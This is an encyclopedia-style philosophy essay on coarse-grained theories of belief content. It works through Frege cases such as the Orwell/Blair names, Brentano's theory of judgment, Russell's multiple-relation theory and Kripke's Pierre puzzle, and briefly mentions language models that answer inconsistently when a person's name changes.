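# Identifying the beliefs of people and AI systems by what they are about

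## What does it mean to identify a belief by its object?

A belief is a state of mind in which someone takes something to be true, for example that it is raining or that George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm*. Philosophers group beliefs with hopes, fears and suspicions as "propositional attitudes", and since the late nineteenth century they have argued about how to tell one belief from another. A theory of belief needs a rule for deciding when two people share a belief, and when one person has acquired a new belief rather than put an old one into new words. Coarse-grained accounts distinguish beliefs only by the things they are about and the properties the believer ascribes to those things, not by how the believer thinks of them.

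### Object, content and attitude

Someone who believes that Orwell was born in India has a belief about Orwell, so Orwell is the object of the belief. Its content is what the person takes to be true, that Orwell was born in India. Only the content can be true or false, since the object is a person. The belief that Orwell went to Eton has the same object but different content.

The literature does not use "content" and "object" consistently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, for instance, calls the proposition that someone believes both the content of the belief and its "object", because the believer stands in a relation to it. Below, "object" always means the thing that the belief is about, such as a person, city or planet.

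In 1894 the Polish philosopher Kazimierz Twardowski published a book on the distinction between the content of a thought and its object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kazimierz Twardowski*, he thought people confused the two because the word "presented" is ambiguous. We can call both the thing thought of and the content of the thought "presented", just as we can call both a landscape and the picture of it "painted". Twardowski argued that content and object are distinct because thoughts with different contents can have the same object. For example, a thought of the Roman town Juvavum and a thought of Mozart's birthplace are both thoughts of Salzburg. A coarse-grained theorist needs the distinction as much as anyone but has to be careful with this argument for it. The contents in the example may differ only because "Mozart's birthplace" adds the property of being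 where Mozart was born. If both thoughts used plain names for Salzburg, the coarse-grained theorist would say that their contents are the same.

Content also differs from attitude type, the kind of stance someone takes. Galileo believes that the earth moves, Cardinal Bellarmine fears that it does, and a third person may hope that it does, all with the same content. Galileo also believes many other things, so one attitude type can have many contents. Belief and suspended judgment are attitude types. Some philosophers count disbelief as a separate type, while others treat it as belief in the negation.

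### How finely to divide contents

On the coarse-grained account, beliefs that ascribe the same property to the same thing have the same content, however the believer thinks of the thing. Grzankowski and Buchanan, in *Content Pluralism*, trace this account to the principle that simple propositions *p* and *q* are the same proposition if they predicate precisely the same properties of precisely the same things. They write such a proposition as an ordered pair ⟨α, φ⟩, where α is the thing and φ is the property. The pair is true at a possible world (a complete way things might have been) if and only if α has φ there. The content of the belief that Orwell was born in India is the pair ⟨Orwell, being born in India⟩. Replacing "Orwell" with another name for the same man does not change the pair, because it contains the man and not his name.

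*Frege Cases and Bad Psychological Laws* (Almotahari and Gray, 2020) gives a more general formulation. It defines the referential content of an attitude as the way the attitude represents properties and relations as distributed over objects. The belief that Orwell outlived his first wife and the belief that she outlived him involve the same two people and the same relation, but they distribute the relation differently, so they differ in referential content, and only the first is true. On the coarse-grained account, attitudes with the same referential content have the same content. Almotahari and Gray take no stand on what contents are made of, so a theorist who doesn't want to treat contents as ordered pairs can still accept this rule.

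Philosophers usually call this view Russellian or Millian, after Bertrand Russell and John Stuart Mill. Russell himself would not have applied it to Orwell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, he held that a thing itself could be part of a thought's content only if the thinker could not possibly misidentify it. Only sense data and perhaps the thinker's own self met that condition, and he believed people think of everything else through descriptions. Present-day Russellians drop the restriction, so people and apples can also be part of a thought's content. The rule still covers only beliefs about particular things. The belief that whales are mammals is not about any particular whale, so it needs separate treatment.

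On a fine-grained account, the way the believer thinks of the thing is part of the content. The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the classic argument in 1892. The Babylonians had one name, Hesperus, for the bright body they saw in the evening and another, Phosphorus, for the one they saw in the morning. Both are the planet Venus. They would have found it trivial that Hesperus is Hesperus, but it took an astronomical discovery to establish that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Frege concluded that a name has both a referent and a sense, which is a way of presenting the referent, and that thoughts consist of senses. Others keep the object in the content and attach the way of thinking to it. Grzankowski and Buchanan describe a version, first proposed by Stephen Schiffer and later favoured by François Recanati, in which each object is paired with a mode of presentation. Either way, the fine content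 determines the coarse content, but not the reverse. Followers of Frege can thus agree that every belief about Orwell has a referential content while denying that this is its whole content.

Heck (2012), in *Solving Frege's Puzzle*, takes it that contents have to be fine enough for beliefs to explain what people do and feel. Heck illustrates this with a view much coarser than the Russellians', on which to believe is to stand in a relation to one of the two truth-values. Nobody accepts this view, including Frege, who held that a whole sentence refers to its truth-value. There would be only two things to believe, the true and the false. Everyone has at least one true belief and one false one, so everyone would believe both, and no one's beliefs could explain why that person behaves differently from anybody else. The Russellians' coarse-grained account does far better, because it at least separates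 beliefs about Orwell from beliefs about Dickens. Whether it is fine enough depends on what happens when someone knows one thing under two names.

### One man, two names

Eric Arthur Blair was born on 25 June 1903 in Motihari, in Bengal, then part of British India. He took the pen-name George Orwell, as Taylor recounts in *Orwell*, shortly before his first book came out in 1933. Now put two questions to someone, some time apart:

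- Was George Orwell born in India?
- Was Eric Blair born in India?

The right answer to both questions is yes, because Blair and Orwell are the same man. Lima, in *On Semantic Content, Belief-Content and Belief Ascription*, describes a childhood friend of Blair's from Motihari who has since read some of Orwell's books and seen the author's photograph on the covers without recognising him. The friend supposes that Orwell was born somewhere in England, and so answers yes about Blair and no about Orwell. By the coarse-grained rule, the friend has accepted and rejected the same content.

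This is a Frege case, in which someone thinks of one thing in two ways without realising that it is one thing. The person's answers need not conflict. Someone might learn from a parish register that Blair was born in India and from a book jacket that Orwell was, answer yes when asked about each, and never suspect that the questions concern the same man. This is also a Frege case, although the two answers don't reveal it. A Frege case doesn't require two names either. Heck once watched a cat through a study window and took a minute or two to realise that it was Joe, Heck's own cat, who was supposed to be indoors. Recognition of this sort happens all the time, so it is hard to dismiss Frege cases as philosophers' curiosities.

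Almotahari and Gray define the notion more strictly, as a situation in which someone has *uncoordinated* attitudes about the same object. Two thoughts are coordinated when the way the thinker represents their objects already settles that they are the same, without a separate belief that they are. Logicians achieve this by repeating a letter. *Fa* and *Ga* together entail that something is both *F* and *G*, but *Fa* and *Gb* do not, even if *a* and *b* are the same thing. A well-informed reader who believes that Orwell was born in India and that Orwell went to Eton can immediately conclude that someone born in India went to Eton. Blair's friend, who believes that Blair was born in India and that Orwell went to Eton, can't conclude this from these beliefs alone.

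We can ask a language model the same two questions. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict which words come next, and it answers by doing so. Its answers can also vary with the name used, so they raise the same question about what, if anything, it believes. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* and found that answers often switched between right and wrong when only the name changed. For example, one model gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but gave "actor" for "Jack Back", one of his pseudonyms.

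### Why anyone wants coarse contents

The coarse-grained account may have trouble with Frege cases, but it helps explain how people who think of a thing quite differently can still agree about it. Blair's friend remembers him as a boy from Motihari, in India. A student in Toronto knows him only as the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and has read that this author was born in India. They agree about where he was born, and both disagree with anyone who says he was born in Kent. If the content of each belief included a way of thinking about him, the friend and the student would believe different things, and we would need to explain what their agreement consists in.

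The difficulty also arises in cases without pen-names. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people believe that a physicist, Bob Smith, will solve an important problem, but it is unlikely that they all think of Smith in the same way. Or suppose that Bill says "I am happy" and a listener believes him. The listener believes what Bill said, but does not think of Bill as "I". Fine-grained theorists can reply that agreement requires only *similar* ways of thinking, not identical ones. They then need to explain what counts as similar, using a standard that requires more than a shared referent but less than an identical way of thinking. Coarse-grained theorists do not need such an account, though nobody has shown that one is impossible.

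The other consideration is truth. As Lima observes, whether the belief that Eric Blair was born in Motihari is true seems to depend only on whether that man was born there. Suppose instead that the content of the belief were that *the author of Nineteen Eighty-Four* was born in Motihari. Now imagine that Blair had been born in Motihari but had stayed in the Burma police, and that a man from Leeds had written the novel. The friend's belief about Blair would still be true, but the descriptive content would be false, because it would be about the man from Leeds. This is a strong argument against fine-grained accounts that spell out ways of thinking as descriptions. It is much weaker against Recanati's version, which keeps Blair himself in the content, although the mode of presentation it adds does nothing to determine whether the belief is true.

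Neither consideration proves that contents are *only* coarse. Grzankowski and Buchanan draw the more modest conclusion that people judge sameness of content by two standards, and that a single mental state has many contents of differing grain. To show that contents are only coarse, a theorist has to argue that the friend's thought of Blair and the friend's thought of Orwell differ in some feature of the friend's state of mind other than its content, and most coarse-grained theorists do argue this. Heck remarks that few philosophers hold the pure view, on which belief relates a thinker to a coarse content and nothing more; the usual version adds a third item, a way of taking the content.

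### Belief and reports of belief

Much of the literature on these cases is about sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* opens with an inference about the comic-book reporter Lois Lane, who does not know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. The premises are that Superman is Clark Kent and that Lois believes that Superman can fly. The conclusion is that Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly. This sounds false, though it comes from replacing one name with another name for the same man, which doesn't affect the truth of most sentences. A theory of the English words "believes that" has to explain what goes wrong in the inference, or why nothing does.

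A theory of belief has a different subject from a theory of belief reports. Heck assigns the nature of belief to cognitive psychology and the meaning of belief reports to linguistics, and warns that the everyday sentences need not match the states they describe. The positions philosophers have taken show that deciding whether the reports are true does not settle what the beliefs are. Some Russellians hold that the two reports about Lois have the same truth-value and that the second merely misleads. Others accept that the first is true and the second false, but still insist that the contents are the same. Lima disagrees with both, combining a coarse-grained account of what names mean with a fine-grained account of what people believe.

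Not everyone accepts the separation between a theory of belief and a theory of belief reports. On views like Donald Davidson's, facts about what people believe reflect the practice of attributing beliefs to them, so the two theories succeed or fail together. Almotahari and Gray, in *Frege Cases and Rationalizing Explanations*, set belief reports aside but don't claim that this is the only sensible order of work. They think the problems are too hard to warrant strong opinions about where to start.

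The coarse-grained account at issue here is a theory of belief, not of the sentences that report beliefs, and this affects what counts as evidence against it. The sentence "Blair's friend believes that George Orwell was born in India" sounds false, but a coarse-grained theorist may attribute that to how such sentences work. The friend's behavior is harder to dismiss. The friend says no when asked whether Orwell was born in India, and would leave Orwell off a list of writers born there while insisting that Blair was.

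## Can beliefs be directed at things alone, without propositions?

On the usual coarse-grained account, the content of the belief that Orwell was born in India is a pair, and Orwell is only half of it. A more radical theory lets a thing be the whole content of a belief. Other attitudes seem to work like this. People love their children and fear dogs, and neither attitude obviously involves taking anything to be true. Belief seems less likely to work this way. As Sinhababu notes in *Advantages of Propositionalism* (2015), even Michelle Montague, who argues that people can like or love a thing without any proposition being involved, accepts that belief takes propositions. Franz Brentano, by contrast, held that every mental state has a concrete thing as its content, and he worked out how this could be true of belief.

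### Accepting and rejecting things

Brentano first set out the theory in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He thought that before people can judge a thing, it must appear to their minds, as a dragon does when they merely imagine one. When they judge it, they also accept or reject it. Brentano counted perceptions as judgments too, so his theory covers more than beliefs.

Kriegel, in *Brentano on Judgment*, reconstructs Brentano's theory from two claims. Every judgment affirms or denies that something exists, and the affirming or denying belongs to the attitude, not to the content. The content is therefore just the thing itself. Kriegel's model is the everyday phrase "believes in", as in "Jimmy believes in Santa Claus". On Brentano's view, this sentence describes Jimmy's state of mind accurately, and "Jimmy believes that Santa Claus exists" is a misleading way of putting it.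 Most philosophers would instead treat the first sentence as short for the second.

Negative judgments show why Brentano's theory needs disbelief as a basic state. He treated the judgment that there are no dragons as the rejection of a dragon. Its content couldn't be the absence of dragons, because he refused to count absences among the things there are. The negation therefore belongs to the type of attitude rather than to its content. Philosophers who believe in propositions can explain disbelief as belief in a negation, but Brentano could not, because a dragon has no negation. If belief were the only attitude, he could describe someone who believes in zebras but not someone who is convinced that there are no dragons.

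### From "believes that" to "believes in"

The theory covers all beliefs only if every report of the form "believes that" has an equivalent with "believes in" or "disbelieves in". Kriegel, in *Belief-that and Belief-in*, takes Brentano's treatment of the sentence forms in Aristotle's logic and turns it into paraphrases of belief reports:

| Ordinary report | Paraphrase |
|---|---|
| S believes that some dogs are cute | S believes in a cute dog |
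| S believes that some dogs are not cute | S believes in a non-cute dog |
| S believes that no dogs are cute | S disbelieves in a cute dog |
| S believes that all dogs are cute | S disbelieves in a non-cute dog |
| S believes that if a dog is three-legged, it is cute | S disbelieves in a three-legged non-cute dog |

The existential claim that some dogs are cute is the easy case. The universal claim that all dogs are cute is more surprising, because an affirmation about dogs becomes a denial. This works because all dogs are cute exactly when no dog fails to be cute. The table also shows that only some negations move into the attitude. In "some dogs are not cute", the negation stays in the content, as part of what the dog is like. A negation moves into the attitude when it denies that a certain kind of thing exists.

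Singular claims, which are about one particular thing, matter most for a coarse-grained account. Kriegel paraphrases the belief that Beyoncé is famous as belief in a famous Beyoncé. By the same method, the belief that Orwell was born in India becomes belief in an Indian-born Orwell. Kriegel finds this more appealing than following Leibniz, who would have read "Beyoncé is famous" as "All Beyoncés are famous". By the fourth line of the table, that reading gives disbelief in a non-famous Beyoncé, which would be correct even if Beyoncé had never existed.

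The meaning of "an Indian-born Orwell" is unclear. If names abbreviate descriptions, the belief is in an Indian-born individual with Orwell's central properties, whatever those are. If "Orwell" just refers to the man, Kriegel suggests reading "Indian-born-Orwell" as a name in its own right, but admits that it is then unclear what the name refers to. Brentano's answer was that Beyoncé and Famous-Beyoncé are two objects in the same place at the same time, which is hard to reconcile with his aim of shortening the list of what exists. A coarse-grained theorist still needs to treat "Indian-born-Orwell" as a name, or do something similar, because the descriptive reading makes how the believer thinks of Orwell part of the content.

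### Why accept the theory, and what it costs

If "believes that some dogs are cute" can be paraphrased as "believes in a cute dog", the reverse is equally possible, and nothing so far shows which sentence describes the mind better. Kriegel grants this. Brentano preferred "believes in" because it requires fewer kinds of entities, as he explained in a 1906 letter to his student Anton Marty. If the content of every judgment is a concrete thing, propositions are unnecessary. Facts are unnecessary too, because dogs themselves make the belief in dogs true.

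He supported this with a regress argument. Suppose the fact that Julius exists is what makes the belief in a dog called Julius true. Anyone who says so must also believe in that fact, and something must make this second belief true. If the fact can do that by itself, then Julius could have made the first belief true by himself. If another fact is needed, the same question arises about belief in that fact, and so on without end.

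Kriegel finds another of Brentano's arguments cogent. In it, someone wonders whether there is a starving person somewhere wearing a mask, then decides that, with so many hungry people in the world, there probably is. The thinker has the same masked person in mind throughout, so the commitment that comes with the decision must lie in the attitude. A defender of propositions can accept nearly all of this, holding that the thinker first entertains a proposition and then believes it, so that the content stays the same while the attitude changes. The argument is good evidence that commitment lies in the attitude, but it doesn't show that the content is a thing rather than a proposition.

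Kriegel concedes that Brentano's theory has two problems. One is explaining systematicity, the fact that anyone who can judge that Mary loves John can also judge that John loves Mary. This is easy to explain if the two contents have the same parts in a different arrangement. But Brentano treats these judgments as a belief in a John-loving Mary and a belief in a Mary-loving John, and on his theory these contents have no parts in common. Kriegel hopes that links between a thinker's concepts might explain the connection, just as someone who knows that Rottweilers are dogs can't fear a Rottweiler without fearing a dog. But Kriegel has not worked out this explanation and acknowledges that the theory still needs one.

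The other problem is complexity. "Some cat is white and some dog is brown" is easy to handle, since it can express two beliefs at once. "Some cat is white or some dog is brown" is much harder. Someone may believe this without believing in a white cat or in a brown dog, and Brentano would not have wanted strange objects that are either-a-white-cat-or-a-brown-dog. He instead defined "or" using "and" and "not", and then brought in judgments about judgments. The belief becomes disbelief in a combination of two correct disbeliefs held by one person, one in a white cat and the other in a brown dog. But a child can surely believe that some cat is white or some dog is brown before having any concept of a correct disbelief. This is a problem for Brentano because he meant to describe what goes on in people's minds, though a logician could ignore it because the paraphrase is true whenever the original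 is.

Sinhababu also raises a more general objection to attitudes directed at things. He imagines that Jenny wants to make love to Johnny Depp and that Charles, a cannibal, wants to eat him. If the content of each desire is just Johnny Depp, the two want the same thing, and their desires can't explain why they would behave so differently. Sinhababu is arguing against theories of desire, liking and fear, and his objection doesn't apply to Brentano's theory of belief. An Indian-born Orwell and an Eton-educated Orwell are different contents, so the two beliefs can have different effects. But Brentano avoids the objection only by building the property into the thing, and a thing with a property built in looks very much like the pair ⟨Orwell, being born in India⟩ that it was supposed to replace.

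### Is disbelief just belief in the negation?

Brentano has to treat disbelief as a separate attitude, but philosophers who accept propositions don't. Smart, in *Disbelief Is a Distinct Doxastic Attitude*, observes that epistemologists often list belief, disbelief and suspended judgment as three attitudes, then add in passing that to disbelieve *p* is to believe not-*p*. This view is simpler because everyone agrees that people believe negations, and it doesn't posit a separate attitude of disbelief.

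Smart's main argument is a story about Alfred, who grows up in an isolated community that never mentions gods, and so has no attitude towards the proposition that God exists. He moves to the city, where a street preacher convinces him that God exists. When he learns that many people disagree, he becomes an agnostic, and later the problem of evil makes him an atheist. If disbelief is only belief in a negation, Alfred the atheist believes a different proposition, that God does not exist. He neither believes that God exists nor suspends judgment about it. Since this view allows no other attitudes, he has none towards that proposition, just as in childhood. Smart thinks this can't be right, because Alfred has considered the proposition and rejected it. Alfred's credence in it, his degree of belief, has also fallen without disappearing.

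The obvious reply is that believing it false that God exists is already an attitude towards the proposition that God exists, perhaps because the shorter proposition is part of the longer one. But suppose Alfred returns to theism and now rejects the proposition that God does not exist. The reply doesn't cover this case, because that proposition is not part of what he believes.

A more plausible proposal is that accepting a negation amounts to rejecting what it negates. Smart answers with the example of dialetheists, philosophers who hold that some contradictions are true. A dialetheist may believe both *p* and not-*p*. On this proposal, the dialetheist would then both accept and reject *p*, and Smart says that not even dialetheists think anyone can do that. Smart admits that this answer isn't decisive, since some philosophers doubt that anyone can knowingly believe a contradiction.

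Smart also thinks that people can disbelieve something without believing its negation, and gives three cases:

- Hank thinks that there is no truth about whether Brita was brave, because she never faced danger. He rejects the claim that she was brave and also the claim that she wasn't.
- Elle, a student, works out the meaning of the sentence "Buffalo buffalo buffalo" and rejects the idea that it is true. Then she remembers hearing that some nonsense is neither true nor false, and suspends judgment on whether it is false.
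- Riley tries to remember which of two Corvettes at a car show was red, the '65 or the '67. He recalls that it was the '67, and in doing so rejects the '65. It never occurs to him to think that the red one was *not* the '65.

Hank's case will persuade only those who think someone can reason as he does, and Elle's depends on her not distinguishing "false" from "not true". Riley's case is the most ordinary, and it depends on what counts as having a belief. If a friend asked whether the red one was the '65, Riley would say no at once, and many philosophers would conclude that he had believed all along that it wasn't. Smart says that Riley was only disposed to form that belief. Smart then has to explain why Riley's *disbelief* about the '65 isn't also just a disposition. The explanation, which is reasonable but not conclusive, is that the '65 was one of the two options he had in mind.

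Disbelief, as Smart understands it, has a proposition as its content, so the argument doesn't directly support Brentano. But it does make Brentano's basic attitude of rejection seem less eccentric, because there are reasons to posit such an attitude that have nothing to do with dragons or absences.

### Belief as a relation to several things

Bertrand Russell also wanted to do without propositions, but he kept the thing and the property apart. In Shakespeare's play, Othello falsely believes that Desdemona loves Cassio. Russell argued that this belief can't be a relation to Desdemona's love for Cassio, because no such love exists, and he could not see how there could be a false proposition for it to be a relation to instead. So from 1910 he held that the belief relates Othello to several things at once, namely Desdemona, loving and Cassio, all of which exist whether or not the belief is true.

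Moltmann (2013), in *Propositions and Attitudinal Objects*, develops a modern version of Russell's theory. Russell needed a different belief relation for each number of things a belief could be about. Moltmann uses a single relation with two places, one for the believer and one that can hold any number of items. Moltmann analyzes "John thinks that Mary likes Bill" as THINK(John; LIKE, Mary, Bill). The items after the semicolon remain several things in an order and don't form a proposition. John connects them by predicating liking of Mary and Bill.

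Some of Moltmann's evidence comes from grammar. If "that" clauses stood for propositions, we should be able to put "the proposition" in front of them. This works for "believes" but not for most verbs that take "that" clauses. We can say "John hopes that he will win" but not "John hopes the proposition that he will win." This is evidence about reports of attitudes, but Moltmann takes it to reveal something about the attitudes too, namely that John's hope is about his winning and isn't directed at a proposition.

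Moltmann's account can also be as coarse as the pair it replaces. A father and his five-year-old son can both believe that five plus five is ten, although they surely think of these numbers in different ways. Moltmann says that in such a case only the numbers themselves need matter to what the two believe.

### Desdemona and Cassio

An account like Russell's has to distinguish Othello's belief that Desdemona loves Cassio from the belief that Cassio loves Desdemona, although both involve the same things. Griffin, in *Wittgenstein's criticism of Russell's theory of judgment*, calls this the direction problem and points out that it is wider than this, since nothing said so far prevents Othello from believing the nonsense "loves Cassio Desdemona", which also involves just these three things.

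Russell tried several solutions. In 1910 he said that loving itself runs from Desdemona to Cassio or from Cassio to Desdemona. The philosopher G. F. Stout objected that loving has a direction only when it actually relates two people, and in Othello's belief it is just one of the items being related. By 1912 Russell held that the belief relation puts the items in order. He gave this up because the items are the real Desdemona and the real Cassio, and Othello can't make Desdemona love Cassio by believing that she does.

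In a 1913 book manuscript, Russell added the logical form of a two-place relation. This was meant to exclude nonsense such as "loves Cassio Desdemona", since nothing has that form. The form is also enough to settle the belief that *A* is similar to *B*, which is the same as the belief that *B* is similar to *A*. But it doesn't settle who loves whom, so Russell added relations of position. Othello's belief now concerned a complex in which loving relates two people, with Desdemona in the first position and Cassio in the second. The problem of order doesn't recur for these relations, because they hold between a person and a complex, and swapping the two would produce nonsense. Russell never finished the book. His student Ludwig Wittgenstein had objected that if "mortality" is treated as a name, like "Socrates", nothing rules out the judgment that mortality is Socrates. According to Griffin,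 Wittgenstein's criticisms persuaded Russell that the whole approach was unsatisfactory.

Moltmann reserves one position for the property or relation and matches the remaining positions to the roles in it, such as lover and beloved. The thinker's act gives these positions their significance. Othello predicates loving of Desdemona and Cassio, in that order, without having to bring them together in the world, and he is right if Desdemona loves Cassio. This seems to me the best answer to the problem Russell couldn't solve, though it assumes that a mind can predicate one thing of another.

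Crawford (2014), in *Propositional or Non-Propositional Attitudes?*, shows that what someone believes depends on the order of the things the belief is about, as well as on the things themselves. Suppose that Hillary believes that all dogs bark and that Bill believes everything Hillary does. It should follow that Bill believes that all dogs bark. Michael Jubien, another critic of propositions, reads the second premise as saying that if belief relates Hillary to some things in a specific way, it relates Bill to them in that way too. Crawford objects that the conclusion doesn't formally follow, because Jubien's versions of the first premise and the conclusion don't mention ways. If the second premise doesn't mention them either, Bill might believe only that all barkers are dogs, which concerns the same things in a different order. Crawford's remedy is to let Hillary and Bill share a *type of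 act*, predicating certain things of others in a certain way.

Several people can share such a type as what they believe, so Crawford asks whether it is a proposition. He grants that it is if "proposition" means whatever several people can believe. It would still not be the abstract, mind-independent object that Jubien attacked. Whether we call the type a proposition matters little for the coarse-grained account, because Almotahari and Gray's rule already separates beliefs that distribute a relation differently over the same people, and a theorist can apply that rule to acts of predication as well as to pairs.

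Van der Schaar (2025), in *Russell on Judgment and the Judging Subject*, says that the theory is attracting interest again, and thinks that the order problem is a symptom of a deeper one, which is that Russell studied belief from outside, through reports about Othello, and never explained what someone does in judging that Desdemona loves Cassio. Moltmann has also moved away from the theory. *Attitudinal Objects* (Moltmann, 2018) treats a "that" clause as describing a particular belief by giving the conditions under which it is true, and sees no reason to suppose that the belief has parts corresponding to Desdemona, Cassio and loving. On this view, the belief that Desdemona loves Cassio differs from the belief that Cassio loves Desdemona because different conditions make them true.

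### Accepting and rejecting the same man

These accounts don't resolve the case of Blair's childhood friend, who says that Eric Blair was born in India and that George Orwell wasn't. In Brentano's terms, the friend believes in an Indian-born Blair and disbelieves in an Indian-born Orwell. If both names simply refer to the same man, the friend accepts and rejects the same thing. In Moltmann's terms, the friend takes opposite attitudes to the same man and the same property, in the same order.

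Adding disbelief as a separate attitude arguably makes matters worse. If disbelief were belief in a negation, the friend would believe *p* and also believe not-*p*. Those are different contents, and people do sometimes discover that they have held contradictory beliefs. But if disbelief is a separate attitude, the friend accepts and rejects the same content. Smart says not even dialetheists think this is possible, yet the friend does it without any logical confusion, simply by not knowing that Orwell was a pen-name.

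Brentano could avoid the conflict by reading the names as descriptions. The friend would then accept an Indian-born individual with the properties associated with Blair and reject one with those associated with Orwell, but the contents would no longer be coarse-grained. Kriegel raises another possibility when discussing fear. Two people may fear the same animal, one as a Rottweiler and the other only as a big dog, and Kriegel allows that their fears may be different types of mental state. Kriegel also imagines someone who has both concepts without realising that Rottweilers are dogs, which is close to a Frege case. But the difference between these fears comes from the concepts people apply to the animal, and Brentano's distinction between accepting and rejecting does not separate a thought of Blair from a thought of Orwell. A coarse-grained theorist has to find that difference elsewhere,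 perhaps in the ways of taking a proposition that the philosopher Nathan Salmon uses to define disbelief.

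## Why does the coarse-grained view seem to make rational people contradict themselves?

Blair's friend accepts and rejects the same content without making a logical mistake. The best-known case of this kind is the story of Pierre, a Frenchman, in the philosopher Saul Kripke's *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979). Kripke assumes no theory of content and relies only on how we ordinarily work out what people believe from what they say.

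### Pierre's two cities

Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He says "Londres est jolie" because of what he has heard about a famous distant city. Later he moves to an ugly part of London, which he rarely leaves, and picks up English from neighbours who know no French. He learns to call his new city "London", and he says "London is not pretty". When he speaks French he still says "Londres est jolie", because he assumes Londres is somewhere else.

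Kripke uses two principles to infer Pierre's beliefs from his words. Under the disquotational principle, if a normal English speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to "London is not pretty", that person believes that London is not pretty. The same goes for other sentences and languages. Under the principle of translation, if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into another is true too. Together, the principles imply that Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that London is not pretty.

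It is hard to deny that Pierre holds both beliefs. Before he left France, he was like any other Frenchman who thought London pretty, and he hasn't changed his mind since. To defend the English belief, Kripke imagines an electric shock that wipes out Pierre's French past and makes him exactly like his neighbours, who believe that London is not pretty. Destroying someone's memories can't give him a new belief, so Pierre must have had this one before the shock.

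If we add the coarse-grained account, the problem is this:

1. Pierre believes that London is pretty, and he believes that London is not pretty.
2. The content of his belief that London is pretty is ⟨London, being pretty⟩, however he thinks of London.
3. The content of his belief that London is not pretty is the negation of ⟨London, being pretty⟩, however he thinks of London.
4. So Pierre believes a content and its negation.
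5. No rational person believes a content and its negation at the same time.
6. So Pierre is not rational.
7. But Pierre is rational.

To support the last claim, Kripke supposes that Pierre is a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass if he could see it. Kripke says Pierre "lacks information, not logical acumen," because he can't work out by logic alone that Londres is London.

Followers of Frege reject the claims about content. Kripke offers no solution, but suspects that our normal practice of attributing beliefs breaks down in such cases. David Lewis concluded that the puzzle refutes a simple analysis of belief sentences. As *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe* explains, he held that both reports about Pierre are true, but that Pierre believes neither the proposition expressed by "London is pretty" nor the one expressed by "London is not pretty". Salmon allows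 that a rational person can believe a content and its negation, and a few philosophers deny that someone like Pierre is rational.

### Is the coarse-grained account to blame?

Kripke meant the story of Pierre as a defence of coarse-grained accounts of names. Critics object that, on these accounts, someone who says that Cicero was bald and Tully was not contradicts himself, even if he doesn't know that they are the same Roman. Kripke replies that Pierre seems to contradict himself even if we don't assume that names for the same thing are interchangeable. Another of his examples raises the same problem without translation. Peter hears the pianist Paderewski play and later learns of a Polish statesman called Paderewski. Because he thinks that no politician could be a great musician, he concludes that they are two different men.

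The problem isn't limited to names of people and places. In *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles*, Williamson describes Penny, who learns the word "furze" from bushes with yellow flowers and the word "gorse" from bushes with brown needles and no flowers. The words are synonyms, but Penny can't tell that they apply to the same shrub. Williamson concludes that "Penny believes that furze has yellow flowers" and "Penny believes that gorse has yellow flowers" are either both true or both false, although people want to assert the first and deny the second.

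Kripke shows that Pierre can associate the same descriptions with "Londres" and "London", so a follower of Frege can't always explain his beliefs by saying that the descriptions differ. Pierre may know both Londres and London as the capital of England and the home of Buckingham Palace, and still think they are two cities, if he supposes that "Angleterre" and "England" name two countries, each with its own palace. This is a serious problem for accounts that build contents out of descriptions, but not for those that use some other way of thinking of a thing.

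*On Beliefs* (Bjørdal 1996) goes further and argues that Fregeans too must admit contradictory beliefs. Suppose a friend at the concert agreed with Peter that Paderewski was an accomplished musician, and another friend, who knew only the statesman, agreed with Peter that Paderewski was not. If Peter believed the same thing as each friend, he held both beliefs. Bjørdal counts two propositions as contradictory when any fact that makes one true must make the other false, and Peter's beliefs meet this standard whatever senses he attaches to the name.

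A Fregean can answer with a distinction that Boghossian takes from the traditional theory of rationality in *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*. Two thoughts are inconsistent if they can't both be true. They are contradictory only if one is also the negation of the other. Someone who believes that water boils at 100 degrees and that H2O does not is inconsistent, but needs chemistry to find this out. The Fregean can say that Peter's beliefs are inconsistent without being contradictory. A coarse-grained theorist can't, because on that view one of Peter's beliefs is the negation of the other. So although Kripke is right that the puzzle arises for everyone, the coarse-grained theorist has fewer ways to answer it.

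### Frege's constraint

The usual explanation of Pierre's rationality is that he thinks of London in two ways. Philosophers call the general principle Frege's constraint. Rinner (2020), in *Naive Russellians and Schiffer’s Puzzle*, sets it out as Stephen Schiffer formulated it. If someone rationally both believes and disbelieves an object *o* to be a certain way, then there are two modes of presentation, *m* and *m′*, such that:

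- the person believes *o* to be that way under *m*;
- the person disbelieves *o* to be that way under *m′*; and
- the person does not recognise that *m* and *m′* are modes of presentation of the same object.

Disbelieving something here means believing its negation. Salmon's *Constraint with Restraint* gives a version that also covers someone who believes a thing to have a property while merely withholding that belief. Salmon's person thinks of the thing by means of two different "guises" and does not take them to be guises of a single thing. The reason for the constraint is that anyone who rationally believes that one thing is pretty and another is not takes them to be two things, and so must think of them differently, even if they are in fact one.

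The constraint doesn't settle whether modes of presentation are part of a belief's content. Frege's followers include them in the content, while Salmon accepts the constraint but leaves them out. For Salmon, the constraint describes how a rational person can believe and disbelieve the same content, which the ban rules out.

Schiffer thinks that Salmon can't hold both the constraint and coarse contents. Suppose Jane knows that George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans. She thinks that Ralph believes George Eliot was a man, but that he doesn't believe Mary Ann Evans was one. If the names contribute only the woman herself, Jane seems both to believe and to disbelieve something of Eliot, though she knows that Eliot is one person. Salmon answers that not every belief involving Eliot ascribes a property to her. He says that Jane mistakes the single proposition that Eliot was a man for two propositions, one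 that Ralph believes and another that he doesn't.

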